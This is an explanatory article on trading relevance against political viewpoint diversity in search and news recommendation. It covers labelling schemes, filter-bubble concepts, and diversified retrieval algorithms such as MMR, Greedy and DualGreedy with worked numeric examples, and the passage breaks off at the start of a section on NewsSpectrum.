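# Viewpoint diversity in ranked results: trading relevance against political spread

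## What relevance, viewpoint and filter bubble mean

Search engines, news recommenders and AI systems that write answers from retrieved documents first pick a few items from thousands or millions. They pick mainly by relevance, which is the system's score for how well an item matches the query or the user's interests. On a political question, the most relevant items may all lean the same way. Computer scientists have therefore built methods that give up some relevance for a wider range of viewpoints, and social scientists have studied whether changing what people see online changes what they read and think. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, note that the ranking of pages influences whether searchers see uniform or varied viewpoints, and that this variety is not easy to assess.

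Much of the difficulty is in defining "viewpoint". Suppose someone types "should the US put tariffs on Canada and Mexico" into a news search, and the ten most relevant articles all come from left-leaning outlets and oppose the tariffs. All ten are on topic, and it isn't obvious what a better list would be.

Replacing one of these articles with one from a right-leaning outlet may not add a different position on the tariffs. On 2 February 2025, for example, the conservative editorial board of the Wall Street Journal attacked President Trump's 25% tariffs on the two countries as part of the "dumbest trade war in history" (The Washington Times, 2025). Adding that editorial would put a conservative newspaper in the list, but all ten articles would still oppose the tariffs. Whether this improves the list depends on what the system counts as a viewpoint.

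### How a system makes a ranked list

Many current systems first turn texts into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text, a user or an item, and the model that produces it gives similar things similar vectors. To compare two embeddings, the system multiplies their corresponding entries and adds up the products. This sum, called the inner product, serves as the relevance score.

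Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the tariff query is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) and an article on what tariffs cost carmakers is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), their inner product is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.98. An article that defends the tariffs as pressure against drug smuggling, at (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), scores 0.86. An avocado recipe at (0.0, 0.2, 0.9) scores 0.12. Top-k retrieval sorts the articles by score and shows the k highest. If k is ten and ten articles about costs score above 0.86, the article defending the tariffs does not appear, although it is also relevant to the query.

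The social network X uses a similar method. It published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, one part of the system turns a user's features and past engagement into an embedding, and another part does the same for every post. From accounts the user does not follow, the system selects the k posts whose embeddings have the highest inner product with the user's, and another model then ranks them. Google also lists, among its many ranking systems, one that matches representations of concepts in queries to those in pages.

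Top-k retrieval scores each item separately, so the tenth article gets the same score whether the nine above it agree with it or contradict it. This ignores variety, which is a property of the whole list. Re-ranking can address this by reordering or reselecting items after retrieval has produced a pool of candidates, say the best 200. It can take account of what is already on the list and weigh relevance against diversity with a balancing factor, λ.

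Google already uses rules of this general type. It removes near-duplicates and generally shows no more than two listings from the same site among the top results. The tariff list could pass both tests, because ten different articles could come from just five sites that all share the same politics. Re-ranking also cannot add articles that retrieval missed, so if all 200 candidates oppose the tariffs, the final ten will too.

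### Four labels for one article

A system that varies viewpoints on purpose needs a viewpoint label for each item, meaning the political leaning or position that a person or model assigns to it. The label can be based on the outlet, the article's overall leaning, its stance on a particular claim, or its framing. These can lead to very different labels, as with the Journal's editorial.

Outlet ratings take the least work, since one rating covers everything an outlet publishes. AllSides, an organisation that rates the bias of mostly American news sources, rates the Wall Street Journal's opinion section Lean Right, at 1.85 on a scale where negative numbers mean left (*Wall Street Journal (Opinion)*). It rates the paper's news pages separately, as Center. Its ratings come largely from blind surveys, in which Americans judge content without knowing the source, and from review panels with members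 from the left, center and right. In a 2025 survey, 543 people put the Journal's opinion section at −2.76, or Lean Left, but the panel overrode them. AllSides (2025) suggests that readers further to the right may regard establishment conservatism as centrist or even left-leaning, in which case an outlet's rating depends partly on who rates it.

Labelling each article separately avoids mislabelling those that depart from their newspaper's usual line. The Media Bias Detector's *Methodology* describes how the University of Pennsylvania project uses a language model to score each article from −5 (strong support for the Democrats) to 5 (strong support for the Republicans). An editorial that attacks a Republican president's trade policy might well score below zero, though its free-market reasoning could move the score closer to the middle. The project's researchers caution that the score may reflect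 only the topic. The model tends to code stories about reproductive rights as Democratic, even if the article advocates nothing, on the grounds that Democratic voters care more about them.

A stance label records whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a stated claim, so it can only be interpreted alongside that claim. For example, the same editorial can oppose the claim "the US should put 25% tariffs on Canada and Mexico" and support the claim "these tariffs will damage the US economy". *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) gives each search result exactly one label (against, neutral or in favour), which the researchers concede misses nuance.

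*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) makes a stronger version of this objection, arguing that tags like these sort arguments into a couple of groups and hide people's reasons for being in them. One remedy is to record several stances at once. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) describes two ways to represent a person's opinion about animal hunting, either as a single number or as a separate stance on each of five concepts. The researchers chose these five from a hundred, partly because opinions varied most on them. Two opponents of hunting could have the same single number but differ widely on the five concepts.

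Framing concerns the reasons directly. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of reality and make them more prominent, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement and remedy. A frame need not contain all four.

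In the Journal's editorial, the problem is damage to an integrated economy in which Canada and Mexico together supply more than half the parts for the American car market. The cause is the administration's decision to impose tariffs, which it justified by citing drug smuggling that, in the board's view, neither country can stop. The board judged that there was "no good reason" for the tariffs and that the US was ignoring treaty obligations to its friends. The implied remedy is to drop the tariffs. A trade unionist might take the same stance but use a different frame, opposing the tariffs as a tax on poor families' groceries. *A Community-Based Approach for Stance Distribution and Argument Organization* (2026) gives a similar example in which two writers oppose a nationwide abortion ban, one on grounds of bodily autonomy and the other because of its consequences for public health.

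There would therefore be a strong reason to add the editorial to the tariff list if the system diversified by outlet, but none if it diversified by stance.

### Varied content and varied politics

In much of the research on recommenders, "diversity" has nothing to do with politics. It means content diversity, or how dissimilar the items in a list are in subject and wording. The stock example, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, use in their survey of the field, is the query "jaguar": a page of nothing but cars fails the person who wanted the animal. A common measure takes the distance between every pair of items in the list (for instance, by how far their embeddings differ in direction) and averages it:

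$$\text{ILAD} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\ \text{dis}_{ij}$$

Here dis<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between items i and j, and ILAD stands for intra-list average distance.

The one-sided tariff list could do well on this measure, because its articles might cover car parts, food prices, treaty law and Canadian politics while all opposing the tariffs. The reverse also occurs. The Media Bias Detector groups articles about the same event by linking those with very similar embeddings, so content diversity within a group is low by design. But its initial ten outlets range from the Huffington Post to Breitbart, so the articles in a group can span the political range of the American press. Mulder and colleagues criticize standard diversification methods on these grounds. The methods put an article on a farmers' strike next to one on coronavirus, while media scholars take diversity to mean different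 opinions about the coronavirus measures.

Political spread is the corresponding quantity for viewpoints, usually the average difference in viewpoint label over all pairs of items. Its value depends heavily on which labels are used. If all ten outlets in the tariff list are rated −2, the spread is 0. Replacing one of them with the Journal, which the panel rates at 1.85, makes nine of the 45 pairs differ by 3.85 and raises the spread to 0.77. The same swap gives a spread of 0.15 with the survey's rating of −2.76, and 0 with stance labels.

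Someone also has to judge how much spread is desirable, because it can't be calculated. A list could give each side equal space, or match the division of opinion among the public or among economists, and these lists would be quite different. Mulder and colleagues note that what a news recommender should do for democracy depends on one's theory of democracy, and that the case for varied viewpoints comes mainly from participatory and deliberative theories.

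### Filter bubble, echo chamber and selective exposure

The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book for the "unique universe of information for each of us" that personalised search results and feeds would create. Other writers have since used the term in different senses. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects competing definitions, including one in which the bubble is a group of people who choose to communicate with each other and exclude outsiders, with no algorithm involved.

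*Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers measured filter bubbles in 40 empirical studies. Some measured what the recommender shows, others what users click or consume, and others what users come to prefer. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the narrowest sense, which is the easiest to test, a filter bubble is a narrowing of what a system shows a person, caused by algorithmic personalisation. If everyone who types the tariff query gets the same one-sided list of ten articles, nobody is in a filter bubble, because personalisation didn't cause the narrowing.

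The term "echo chamber" describes a person's whole media diet. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, uses Jamieson and Cappella's definition of a "bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. Someone who reads only partisan newspapers but also watches the BBC is probably not in one. Data from a single platform therefore cannot show that someone is in an echo chamber, because they leave out what the person reads and watches elsewhere. The term also does not specify a cause, which could be what the media supply, how platforms distribute it or what the person wants. Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023), however, treat "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* as two academic fields' names for the same phenomenon.

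Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them. Albert and colleagues distinguish it from a filter bubble, which is driven by the recommender rather than the user. In practice the two are hard to separate because recommenders learn from users' clicks. If a feed narrows over a year, the cause may be the algorithm, the user's choices or each reinforcing the other, and a researcher cannot tell which from click records alone.

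| Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Two people type the same query, and each gets a list slanted towards their own past clicks | A filter bubble |
| Everyone who types the query gets the same one-sided list | A one-sided ranking, but no filter bubble |
| Given a mixed list, a person opens only the articles they agree with | Selective exposure |
| All of a person's news, online and offline, comes from one side | An echo chamber of unknown cause |
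| A person's feed on one platform comes entirely from one side | None of these yet: the person may have chosen every account in it, and may get other news elsewhere |

### The chain from list to attitude

Anyone who diversifies results to change minds assumes that changing the list will change what people are exposed to, that this will change what they read, and that their reading will change their attitudes. Stray and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system shows, what people engage with and what they think, and argue that each connection needs its own evidence.

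The list may not change because retrieval found no opposing articles, because the labels are wrong, or because the balancing factor gives relevance almost all the weight. Researchers can check this link on a stored collection of articles without involving readers, so such a test provides no evidence about the other three links.

Changing the list may not change a reader's exposure. A new article in ninth place makes no difference to a reader whose screen shows only five articles, and a more varied feed on one app may be a small part of what someone sees in a day.

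People can also ignore the varied viewpoints a system shows them, or open them for reasons that defeat the purpose of showing them. A left-leaning opponent of tariffs who clicks on the Journal's editorial is reading across the political divide if articles are labeled by outlet, but reading a view they already hold if articles are labeled by stance. Stray and colleagues raise a similar possibility about committed conservatives who visit the New York Times. These readers may be choosing the articles closest to conservative views, or may have arrived through a fellow conservative's scornful post.

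Reading may leave attitudes unchanged or harden them. The Reuters Institute distinguishes ideological polarisation, or how far people disagree about issues, from affective polarisation, or how they feel about the other side. An editorial could persuade a reader that tariffs are a mistake without improving that reader's opinion of the people who voted for tariffs.

The designer of a ranking system directly controls only the early part of this chain. The rest depends on psychology and everything else in people's lives, and what people click then affects the next list. So if an experiment changes a ranking but attitudes don't change, researchers can't narrow down which of the four links failed unless they also recorded what people saw and opened.

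## Diversified maximum inner-product search and its greedy algorithms

The simplest way to make a result list less repetitive is to mark an article down if it resembles articles already on the list. Suppose a system has retrieved five articles for the tariff query and can show three. A and B both report what the tariffs cost carmakers, in much the same words. C covers grocery prices, D covers the three countries' trade treaty, and E is a profile of a border town that mentions tariffs in passing. The scores in this example are invented.

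| Article | Relevance | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | | | | |
| B | 0.88 | 0.95 | | | |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | | |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| E | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By relevance alone the list is A, B, C, and someone who has read A learns little from B.

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule for such cases. They called it maximal marginal relevance (MMR), and Wu and colleagues count it among the earliest work on diversifying search results. The most relevant article goes first. Every later place goes to

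$$\arg\max_{D_i \in R \setminus S}\left[\lambda\,\text{Sim}_1(D_i,Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j \in S}\text{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\right]$$

R is the set of retrieved articles, S is the set already on the list, and R∖S is what remains. Sim<sub>1</sub> measures how well article D<sub>i</sub> matches the query Q, and Sim<sub>2</sub> measures how similar two articles are. "Arg max" means the article with the largest bracketed value. The rule subtracts the highest similarity between D<sub>i</sub> and anything on the list, so a single near-duplicate can be enough to keep an article from being chosen. At λ = 1 the rule reproduces the relevance ranking, and at λ = 0 relevance has no effect after the first place.

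With λ = 0.7 and A already on the list, B scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33, C scores 0.38 and D scores 0.40. D takes second place and C takes third. With λ = 0.9, the rule returns A, B, C again. With λ = 0.5, it returns A, D, E. E is included, despite its low similarity to the query, because it is not similar to anything else on the list.

Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, a longer paper on the same method, imagine a reporter who searches a newswire archive for airline disasters. The top result and more than thirty after it are about the crash of TWA Flight 800. They suggest starting with λ at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewriting the query and raising λ to about 0.7. They also tried the method on Reuters articles about Brazil's foreign debt. The relevance ranking placed one article eighth and its duplicate ninth, and at λ = 0.7 the duplicate fell to 19th out of 20.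 Their evidence from users was thin. Five undergraduates tried both rankings without knowing how either worked, and four chose MMR for a final task. The fifth liked the ordinary ranking because "it tends to group more like stories together".

### Moving diversity into the search

MMR is a re-ranking rule, so it can't add articles that retrieval missed. It also has no score for the list as a whole, which makes it hard to say how far a list falls short of the best one. In 2022 a team from Osaka University and Yahoo Japan addressed both problems by building diversity into maximum inner-product search, which is the technical name for top-k retrieval by inner product. Amagata (2024), in *データベース技術をいろんな分野へ!* (a talk by one of the team about taking database techniques to other fields), defines the task as finding the k items in the whole collection that maximize

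$$f(S) = \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{p \in S} p \cdot q \;+\; c\,(1-\lambda)\min_{p,\,p' \in S}\text{dist}(p,p')$$

Here q is the user's vector and p is an item's vector. The left-hand term is λ times the average relevance of the list. The right-hand term increases with the distance between the two closest items, and the constant c scales distances to be comparable to relevance.

The two terms use different vectors. Relevance comes from matrix factorization, which turns a table of ratings into one vector per user and one per item, so that the inner product of the two estimates the rating. Distance comes from Item2Vec, which derives another vector for each item from the same ratings. In Amagata's example from MovieLens, a database of film ratings, one user's five highest inner products all belonged to Harry Potter films. Setting λ to 0.5 kept one of them and replaced the other four with a Batman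 animation, *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, a stand-up show and a thriller. The average inner product fell only from 3.46 to 3.34.

The IP-Greedy algorithm starts with the most relevant item. In each later round it adds the item with the highest score, which is λ times the item's relevance plus c(1 − λ) times the smallest distance between any two items in the resulting list. Scoring every item is slow, so IP-Greedy sorts the items by an upper limit on their relevance, which it can compute quickly from the lengths of the vectors. Adding an item can never increase the smallest distance in the list. So once an item's upper limit, combined with the current smallest distance, can't beat the best score so far, no later item can beat it either, and the round ends. A similar test skips individual items. On MovieLens, with 59,047 films and ten results at λ = 0.5, these shortcuts cut the time per query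 from 254 milliseconds to 14 and produced the same lists.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware k-Maximum Inner Product Search Revisited*, found several faults in this work. IP-Greedy's rule for choosing an item doesn't match the objective, which multiplies each item's relevance by λ/k. The rule multiplies it by λ, so in a list of ten, relevance counts ten times as much as it should. The rule also adds the whole smallest distance in each round, when it should add only the change in that distance. This second error doesn't affect which item is chosen, because the smallest distance before the addition is the same for every candidate in a round. The missing division by k can affect the choice, so it's hard to see why Huang and colleagues regard the second error as more important.

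They also point out that IP-Greedy does not guarantee the quality of its list, and that its worst-case running time grows with the square of the list's length. Finally, they object that the second set of vectors takes extra preparation and adds little, because both sets come from the same ratings. When they gave their own best algorithm Item2Vec distances, the share of a user's film genres it covered on MovieLens fell from 0.765 to 0.685 at λ = 0.5. On reviews of Californian businesses, the extra vectors made less difference and helped in some settings.

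This objection may not apply to political news. A designer could use the second set of vectors to represent viewpoint, which adds information beyond what the relevance score uses. An objective with a single set of vectors can't represent viewpoint separately from relevance.

### Scoring a whole list

Huang and colleagues measure relevance and similarity with the same vectors, and offer two objectives:

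$$f_{avg}(S) = \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{p \in S}\langle p,q\rangle \;-\; \frac{2\mu(1-\lambda)}{k(k-1)}\sum_{p \neq p' \in S}\langle p,p'\rangle$$

$$f_{max}(S) = \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{p \in S}\langle p,q\rangle \;-\; \mu(1-\lambda)\max_{p \neq p' \in S}\langle p,p'\rangle$$

The inner product ⟨p, q⟩ is an item's relevance, and ⟨p, p′⟩ is the similarity of two items. The list S has k items and therefore k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in f<sub>avg</sub> turns the sum over pairs into an average. f<sub>max</sub> uses only the most similar pair. The scaling factor μ has the same role as c did earlier.

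The two objectives can rank the same lists differently. With k = 3, λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the list A, B, E scores 0.172 under f<sub>avg</sub> and the list A, C, D scores 0.167. The first list scores slightly higher even though A and B are near-identical reports on carmakers, because E is so unlike both. Under f<sub>max</sub> the lists score −0.11 and 0.10, because a single pair of very similar items is enough to sharply lower a list's score.

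No single μ suits all data, because vector lengths vary between datasets. For most of their datasets, Huang and colleagues set μ to 0.05 for f<sub>avg</sub> and 0.001 for f<sub>max</sub>. A λ of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that relevance and diversity count equally.

Finding the best list exactly is NP-hard, so no known method keeps the running time from exploding as the collection grows. Huang and colleagues trace this to MMR and to older problems about choosing points that lie far apart. A fast exact search could quickly decide whether a group of people includes k who are all strangers to one another, which is a standard NP-hard problem. Suppose each person has a vector with one entry for every pair of acquaintances, set to 1 if the person belongs to that pair and 0 otherwise. Two people's inner product is then 1 if they know each other and 0 if they don't. With λ = 0, the best list of k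 people scores 0 if k mutual strangers exist and less than 0 if they don't.

Five articles allow only ten lists of three, so a computer can simply check them all. MovieLens allows about 10<sup>41</sup> lists of ten films.

### Greedy and DualGreedy

Greedy, the simpler of Huang and colleagues' two algorithms, begins with the most relevant item. In each later round it computes every remaining item's gain, which is the change in the list's score if that item goes in. It adds the item with the highest gain and stops at k items. Under f<sub>avg</sub> the gain is

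$$\Delta(p,S) = \frac{\lambda}{k}\,(\text{relevance of } p) \;-\; \frac{2\mu(1-\lambda)}{k(k-1)}\,(\text{summed similarity of } p \text{ to the items in } S)$$

With k = 3, λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, both fractions equal 1/6. An article's gain is then its relevance minus its summed similarity to the articles already chosen, all divided by 6.

Greedy picks A first, which adds 0.90/6 to the score. B's similarity to A (0.95) exceeds its relevance (0.88), so adding B next would change the score by −0.07/6. C would add 0.20/6, E would add 0.30/6 and D would add 0.40/6, so Greedy picks D. In the last round, E would add (0.40 − 0.10 − 0.10)/6 = 0.20/6, while B and C would lower the score, so Greedy picks E. The resulting list, A, D, E, scores 1.5/6, or 0.25, which is the highest score of the ten possible lists. The relevance-only list, A, B, C, scores 0.43/6, or about 0.07. Under f<sub>max</sub>, Greedy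 picks the same three articles in the order A, E, D.

Greedy never removes an item it has chosen, which can lead to a worse final list. An item that is highly relevant but similar to most of the other good items will be chosen first and then reduce the gain from later additions. DualGreedy guards against this by building two lists that share no items. In each round, it finds the best addition to each list and makes the one with the higher gain, choosing list 1 if they tie. It stops when both lists are full or when no addition would raise either list's score, then returns the list with the higher score.

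| Round | Best addition to list 1 | Best addition to list 2 | What DualGreedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0.90/6 | A, 0.90/6 | Puts A in list 1 |
| 2 | D, 0.40/6 | B, 0.88/6 | Puts B in list 2 |
| 3 | D, 0.40/6 | D, 0.40/6 | Puts D in list 1 |
| 4 | E, 0.20/6 | E, 0.30/6 | Puts E in list 2 |
| 5 | C, −0.30/6 | C, 0.10/6 | Puts C in list 2 |

No articles remain after the fifth round. List 1 holds A and D and scores 1.3/6. List 2 holds B, E and C and scores 1.28/6. DualGreedy returns list 1, leaving the third place empty, and does worse than Greedy. This happens because the pool is tiny. E would have improved list 1 but was already in list 2. With thousands of candidates, this conflict is rare.

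### Diminishing returns and the one-quarter bound

The advantage of keeping two lists is a mathematical guarantee that depends on submodularity. Submodularity is a form of diminishing returns in which an item never adds more to a list's score than it would have added to the score of a shorter version of that list. Under f<sub>avg</sub>, C adds 0.20/6 to a list that contains only A. If the list contains A and B, C changes the score by (0.80 − 0.60 − 0.60)/6 = −0.40/6. The formula subtracts C's similarity to each article already on the list, so as long as no similarity is negative, a longer list never increases C's gain.

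f<sub>max</sub> lacks this property. Adding C to A alone changes f<sub>max</sub> by 0.80/6 − 0.5 × 0.60, or −0.17. If A and B are both on the list, their similarity of 0.95 is already the maximum, and C doesn't make it any worse. C then adds its full relevance, 0.80/6, or 0.13. C is worth more to the longer list because the damage is already done. Huang and colleagues prove the point with an example of four vectors, which also shows that f<sub>max</sub> lacks the opposite property, increasing returns.

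For submodular scores that never fall below zero, an existing theorem guarantees that the two-list procedure reaches at least a quarter of the best possible score. f<sub>avg</sub> can fall below zero, so Huang and colleagues add a constant to it. The constant, div<sub>max</sub>, is μ(1 − λ) times the highest similarity between any two items in the collection. It is large enough to lift every list's score to zero or more, and since it is the same for all lists, it changes none of DualGreedy's choices. Writing S for DualGreedy's list and S* for the best possible one, the theorem gives

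$$f(S) + div_{max} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{4}\left(f(S^*) + div_{max}\right)$$

and subtracting div<sub>max</sub> from both sides leaves

$$f(S) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{4}f(S^*) - \tfrac{3}{4}div_{max}$$

In the five-article example, f(S*) is 0.25 and div<sub>max</sub> is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so DualGreedy is guaranteed to score at least 0.0625 − 0.356, or about −0.29. It actually scores 0.22, but all ten possible lists, including A, B, C, score above −0.29, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

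The bound would often be this weak for news, because many sites carry the same agency reports almost word for word, so some pair in the collection will have a similarity close to 1. If all vectors have length 1 and μ = 1, the best score can't exceed λ, and the bound can rise above zero only if λ is greater than about 0.75. A smaller μ makes the bound more informative but reduces the weight on diversity. Huang and colleagues also give a bound for Greedy, which they say depends on the data and holds only if λ is close to 1. Tests would therefore be needed to show whether either algorithm works well on news.

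### Making the search fast

These algorithms search the entire collection, so speed matters more than it does for reordering 200 candidates. Let n be the number of items and d the number of entries in each vector. In a simple version of Greedy, each of the k rounds compares each of the n items with up to k items on the list, and each comparison takes d multiplications. The running time grows in proportion to n, d and the square of k, written O(ndk²).

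Much of this work is repeated, because E's similarity to A doesn't change when D joins A on the list. The algorithm can instead keep a running total for each candidate and add only its similarity to the item just added. For a list of ten, this cuts the number of comparisons between items from 45 per candidate to 9. Under f<sub>max</sub>, the algorithm stores each candidate's highest similarity so far instead of the total. This reduces the running time of both Greedy and DualGreedy to O(ndk) without changing the results.

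Every round still visits every item. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues organize the collection in advance with a Ball-Cone Tree. They start with all the items in one group, find two that lie far apart, and assign every other item to the nearer of the two. They then split the resulting groups in the same way until no group holds more than 100 items. For every group, the tree stores a centre c and a radius r, which describe a ball that contains all the group's vectors.

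The ball gives an upper limit on the gain of anything inside it:

$$\max_{p \in \text{group}} \Delta(p,S) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda}{k}\left(\langle q,c\rangle + r\lVert q\rVert\right)$$

‖q‖ is the length of the query vector. The bracket is the highest relevance that any vector in the ball could have, and similarity to the chosen items can only reduce the gain. If the limit is no higher than the best gain found so far in the round, the search skips the whole group. In the second round of the five-article example, D's gain is 0.40/6, so the search can skip any group whose relevance can't exceed 0.40. It still has to examine B, which has high relevance but a negative gain.

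In the smallest groups, the search tests items individually. The items are sorted by distance from the centre, farthest first, and each item's distance sets an upper limit on its relevance. Once one item fails this test, the rest of the group fails too. The tree also stores each item's length and angle from the centre, which describe a cone. For items that pass the first test, this cone gives a tighter limit, the highest relevance that a vector with that length and angle could have. Only items that pass both tests might need the full calculation.

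The tree doesn't change the results. In the worst case it saves no time, and it works best at high λ because its limits don't include the similarity penalty. For DualGreedy with f<sub>avg</sub> on MovieLens, a query took 1.62 milliseconds at λ = 0.9 and 22.9 milliseconds at λ = 0.1. Building the tree for the largest dataset, with about 32 million items, took just under an hour.

Researchers are still trying to make these searches faster. *Fast Diverse Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how to search for close but varied points without first retrieving all the relevant ones.

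### Similarities below zero

Submodularity, the one-quarter bound and the tree all require non-negative inner products. Huang and colleagues ensured this with non-negative matrix factorization, which produces vectors with no negative entries. Text embeddings generally have negative entries, so their inner products can be negative.

In that case, adding one article can increase another's gain, so f<sub>avg</sub> is no longer submodular. The tree search can also wrongly skip articles. Suppose a sixth article has a relevance of 0.35 and a similarity of −0.20 to A. Its gain in the second round is (0.35 + 0.20)/6 = 0.55/6, which is higher than D's 0.40/6. But the tree's upper limit for it could be as low as 0.35/6, and the search would then skip it, even though a diversified search should find articles that point away from those already on the list.

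For vectors of length 1, a simple fix is to replace each similarity s with (1 + s)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) does this for a related method. Making this change in f<sub>avg</sub> and doubling μ would leave Greedy's choices the same, because every candidate in a round would receive the same extra penalty. However, the penalty would loosen the tree's limits and further weaken the one-quarter bound. Relevance scores would need a similar adjustment if any were negative.

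Chen and colleagues use the determinantal point process, a probability model that physicists first used for particles that repel each other. It favours sets whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the items' vectors span, so near-duplicates shrink it. For two articles it equals 1 − s², which is about 0.10 for A and B and 0.91 for A and D. f<sub>avg</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> compare only pairs, but the determinant also shrinks when one item is a blend of two others. Finding the most probable set is NP-hard here as well, according to *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017), so Chen and colleagues also add items greedily, with a factor θ that works like λ. On Netflix data their method averaged 0.73 milliseconds per list, against 0.23 for MMR. In their four-week trial in a film recommender, users who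 got films from the determinantal method watched 1.33% more titles than users who got the most relevant films, and with MMR the increase was 0.84%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. *MAP Inference for Customized Determinantal Point Processes* suggests that the standard greedy version is practical only at the end of a recommendation pipeline, with perhaps 5,000 candidates left, which makes it a tool for re-ranking.

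### Tests on films, shops and music

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten recommendation datasets covering films, music, recipes, local businesses and online shopping. None of the datasets is political. The smallest has 17,770 items and the largest about 32 million. For each dataset, they drew 100 users at random and generated lists for them. Four datasets had usable categories, such as film genres, which they used to judge the quality of the lists.

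One measure was coverage, the share of the categories in a user's past ratings that also appear in the recommended list. The other was the correlation between the mix of categories in the user's ratings and the mix in the list. For ten films from MovieLens at λ = 0.5, the tree-based versions gave these results:

| Method | Genre coverage | Correlation with user's genre mix | Query time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
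| Relevance only | 0.682 | 0.806 | 3.41 |
| IP-Greedy | 0.684 | 0.806 | 7.38 |
| Greedy, f<sub>avg</sub> | 0.752 | 0.817 | 3.29 |
| Greedy, f<sub>max</sub> | 0.747 | 0.818 | 0.52 |
| DualGreedy, f<sub>avg</sub> | 0.765 | 0.829 | 8.55 |
| DualGreedy, f<sub>max</sub> | 0.742 | 0.820 | 1.35 |

IP-Greedy barely differs from relevance-only search here, as one would expect if it gives relevance too much weight. DualGreedy with f<sub>avg</sub> covers the most genres, but Greedy achieves most of that coverage in well under half the time. Some of the diversified searches are faster than relevance-only search because it visits every item without a tree. On the larger datasets, that speed advantage disappears for f<sub>avg</sub>. With the Yahoo! music data at λ = 0.5, DualGreedy with f<sub>avg</sub> raised coverage from 0.392 to 0.451 but took 164 milliseconds per query, compared with 31 for relevance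 alone.

λ turned out to be a poor control for genre coverage. On MovieLens, DualGreedy with f<sub>avg</sub> covered 0.736 of a user's genres at λ = 0.9 and 0.743 at λ = 0.1, with a peak of 0.765 in between. Most of the improvement over relevance-only search came from adding any diversity term at all. Pushing further sometimes did harm: with the Californian businesses, coverage at λ = 0.1 was 0.185, slightly below the 0.193 for relevance alone.

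A penalty on similarity also doesn't guarantee that any particular category will appear. *Categorical Diversity-Aware Inner Product Search* (Hirata, Amagata and colleagues, 2023) lets the user set how many results come from each category, for example two adventure films and one each of mystery, fantasy and animation. Every film must be at least as relevant as the one that ranks, say, 100th for that user, and the search leaves a place empty if no film qualifies. If the categories were political leanings, this would be a fixed quota for each side.

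Good results on films don't show that these methods would widen anyone's political reading, because both quality measures compare the list with what the user already chose. If a reader's history contained only left-leaning articles and the categories were political leanings, a list of ten left-leaning articles would get the maximum coverage score. Penalizing similarity also promotes diversity of content, which need not be political. If A, D and E all opposed the tariffs, and B were a reply to A that defended them but quoted A at length, greedy would still leave out B, the only article defending the tariffs, for being too similar to A. Systems that apply diversified search to political news, such as DiversiNews and PRISM, therefore need some way to distinguish political diversity from content diversity.

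## DiversiNews and PRISM, two systems for politically varied news retrieval

*DiversiNews* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that suggests further political news to someone who has just opened an article, in the hope of weakening echo chambers. The system applies the search that the same four researchers developed for Greedy and DualGreedy.

Its first page imitates a social media feed. Clicking a headline opens the article on the left of the screen and a list of related articles on the right. Each entry gives the title, an excerpt, the outlet, the outlet's political rating and a similarity score, and a chart summarizes the list's political ratings. The reader can set λ with a slider to decide how much relevance to give up.

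DiversiNews uses the open article as the query. A text encoder turns it and every article in the corpus into embeddings. DiversiNews then searches for a list with a high f<sub>avg</sub>, the objective that rewards similarity to the query and penalizes similarity between the listed articles. The encoder can be Sentence-BERT or AnglE, which both specialize in judging whether two texts have similar meanings, or Llama 2, a general-purpose language model. Sun and colleagues gave none of them extra training on politics.

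The search itself does not use political ratings. Sun and colleagues expect the encoders to capture political perspective through writing style and word choice. This lets the system work in places where no left-right scale fits, and they give Singapore as an example. But it also means the diversity term penalizes any resemblance between two articles, political or not.

### NewsSpectrum and its ratings

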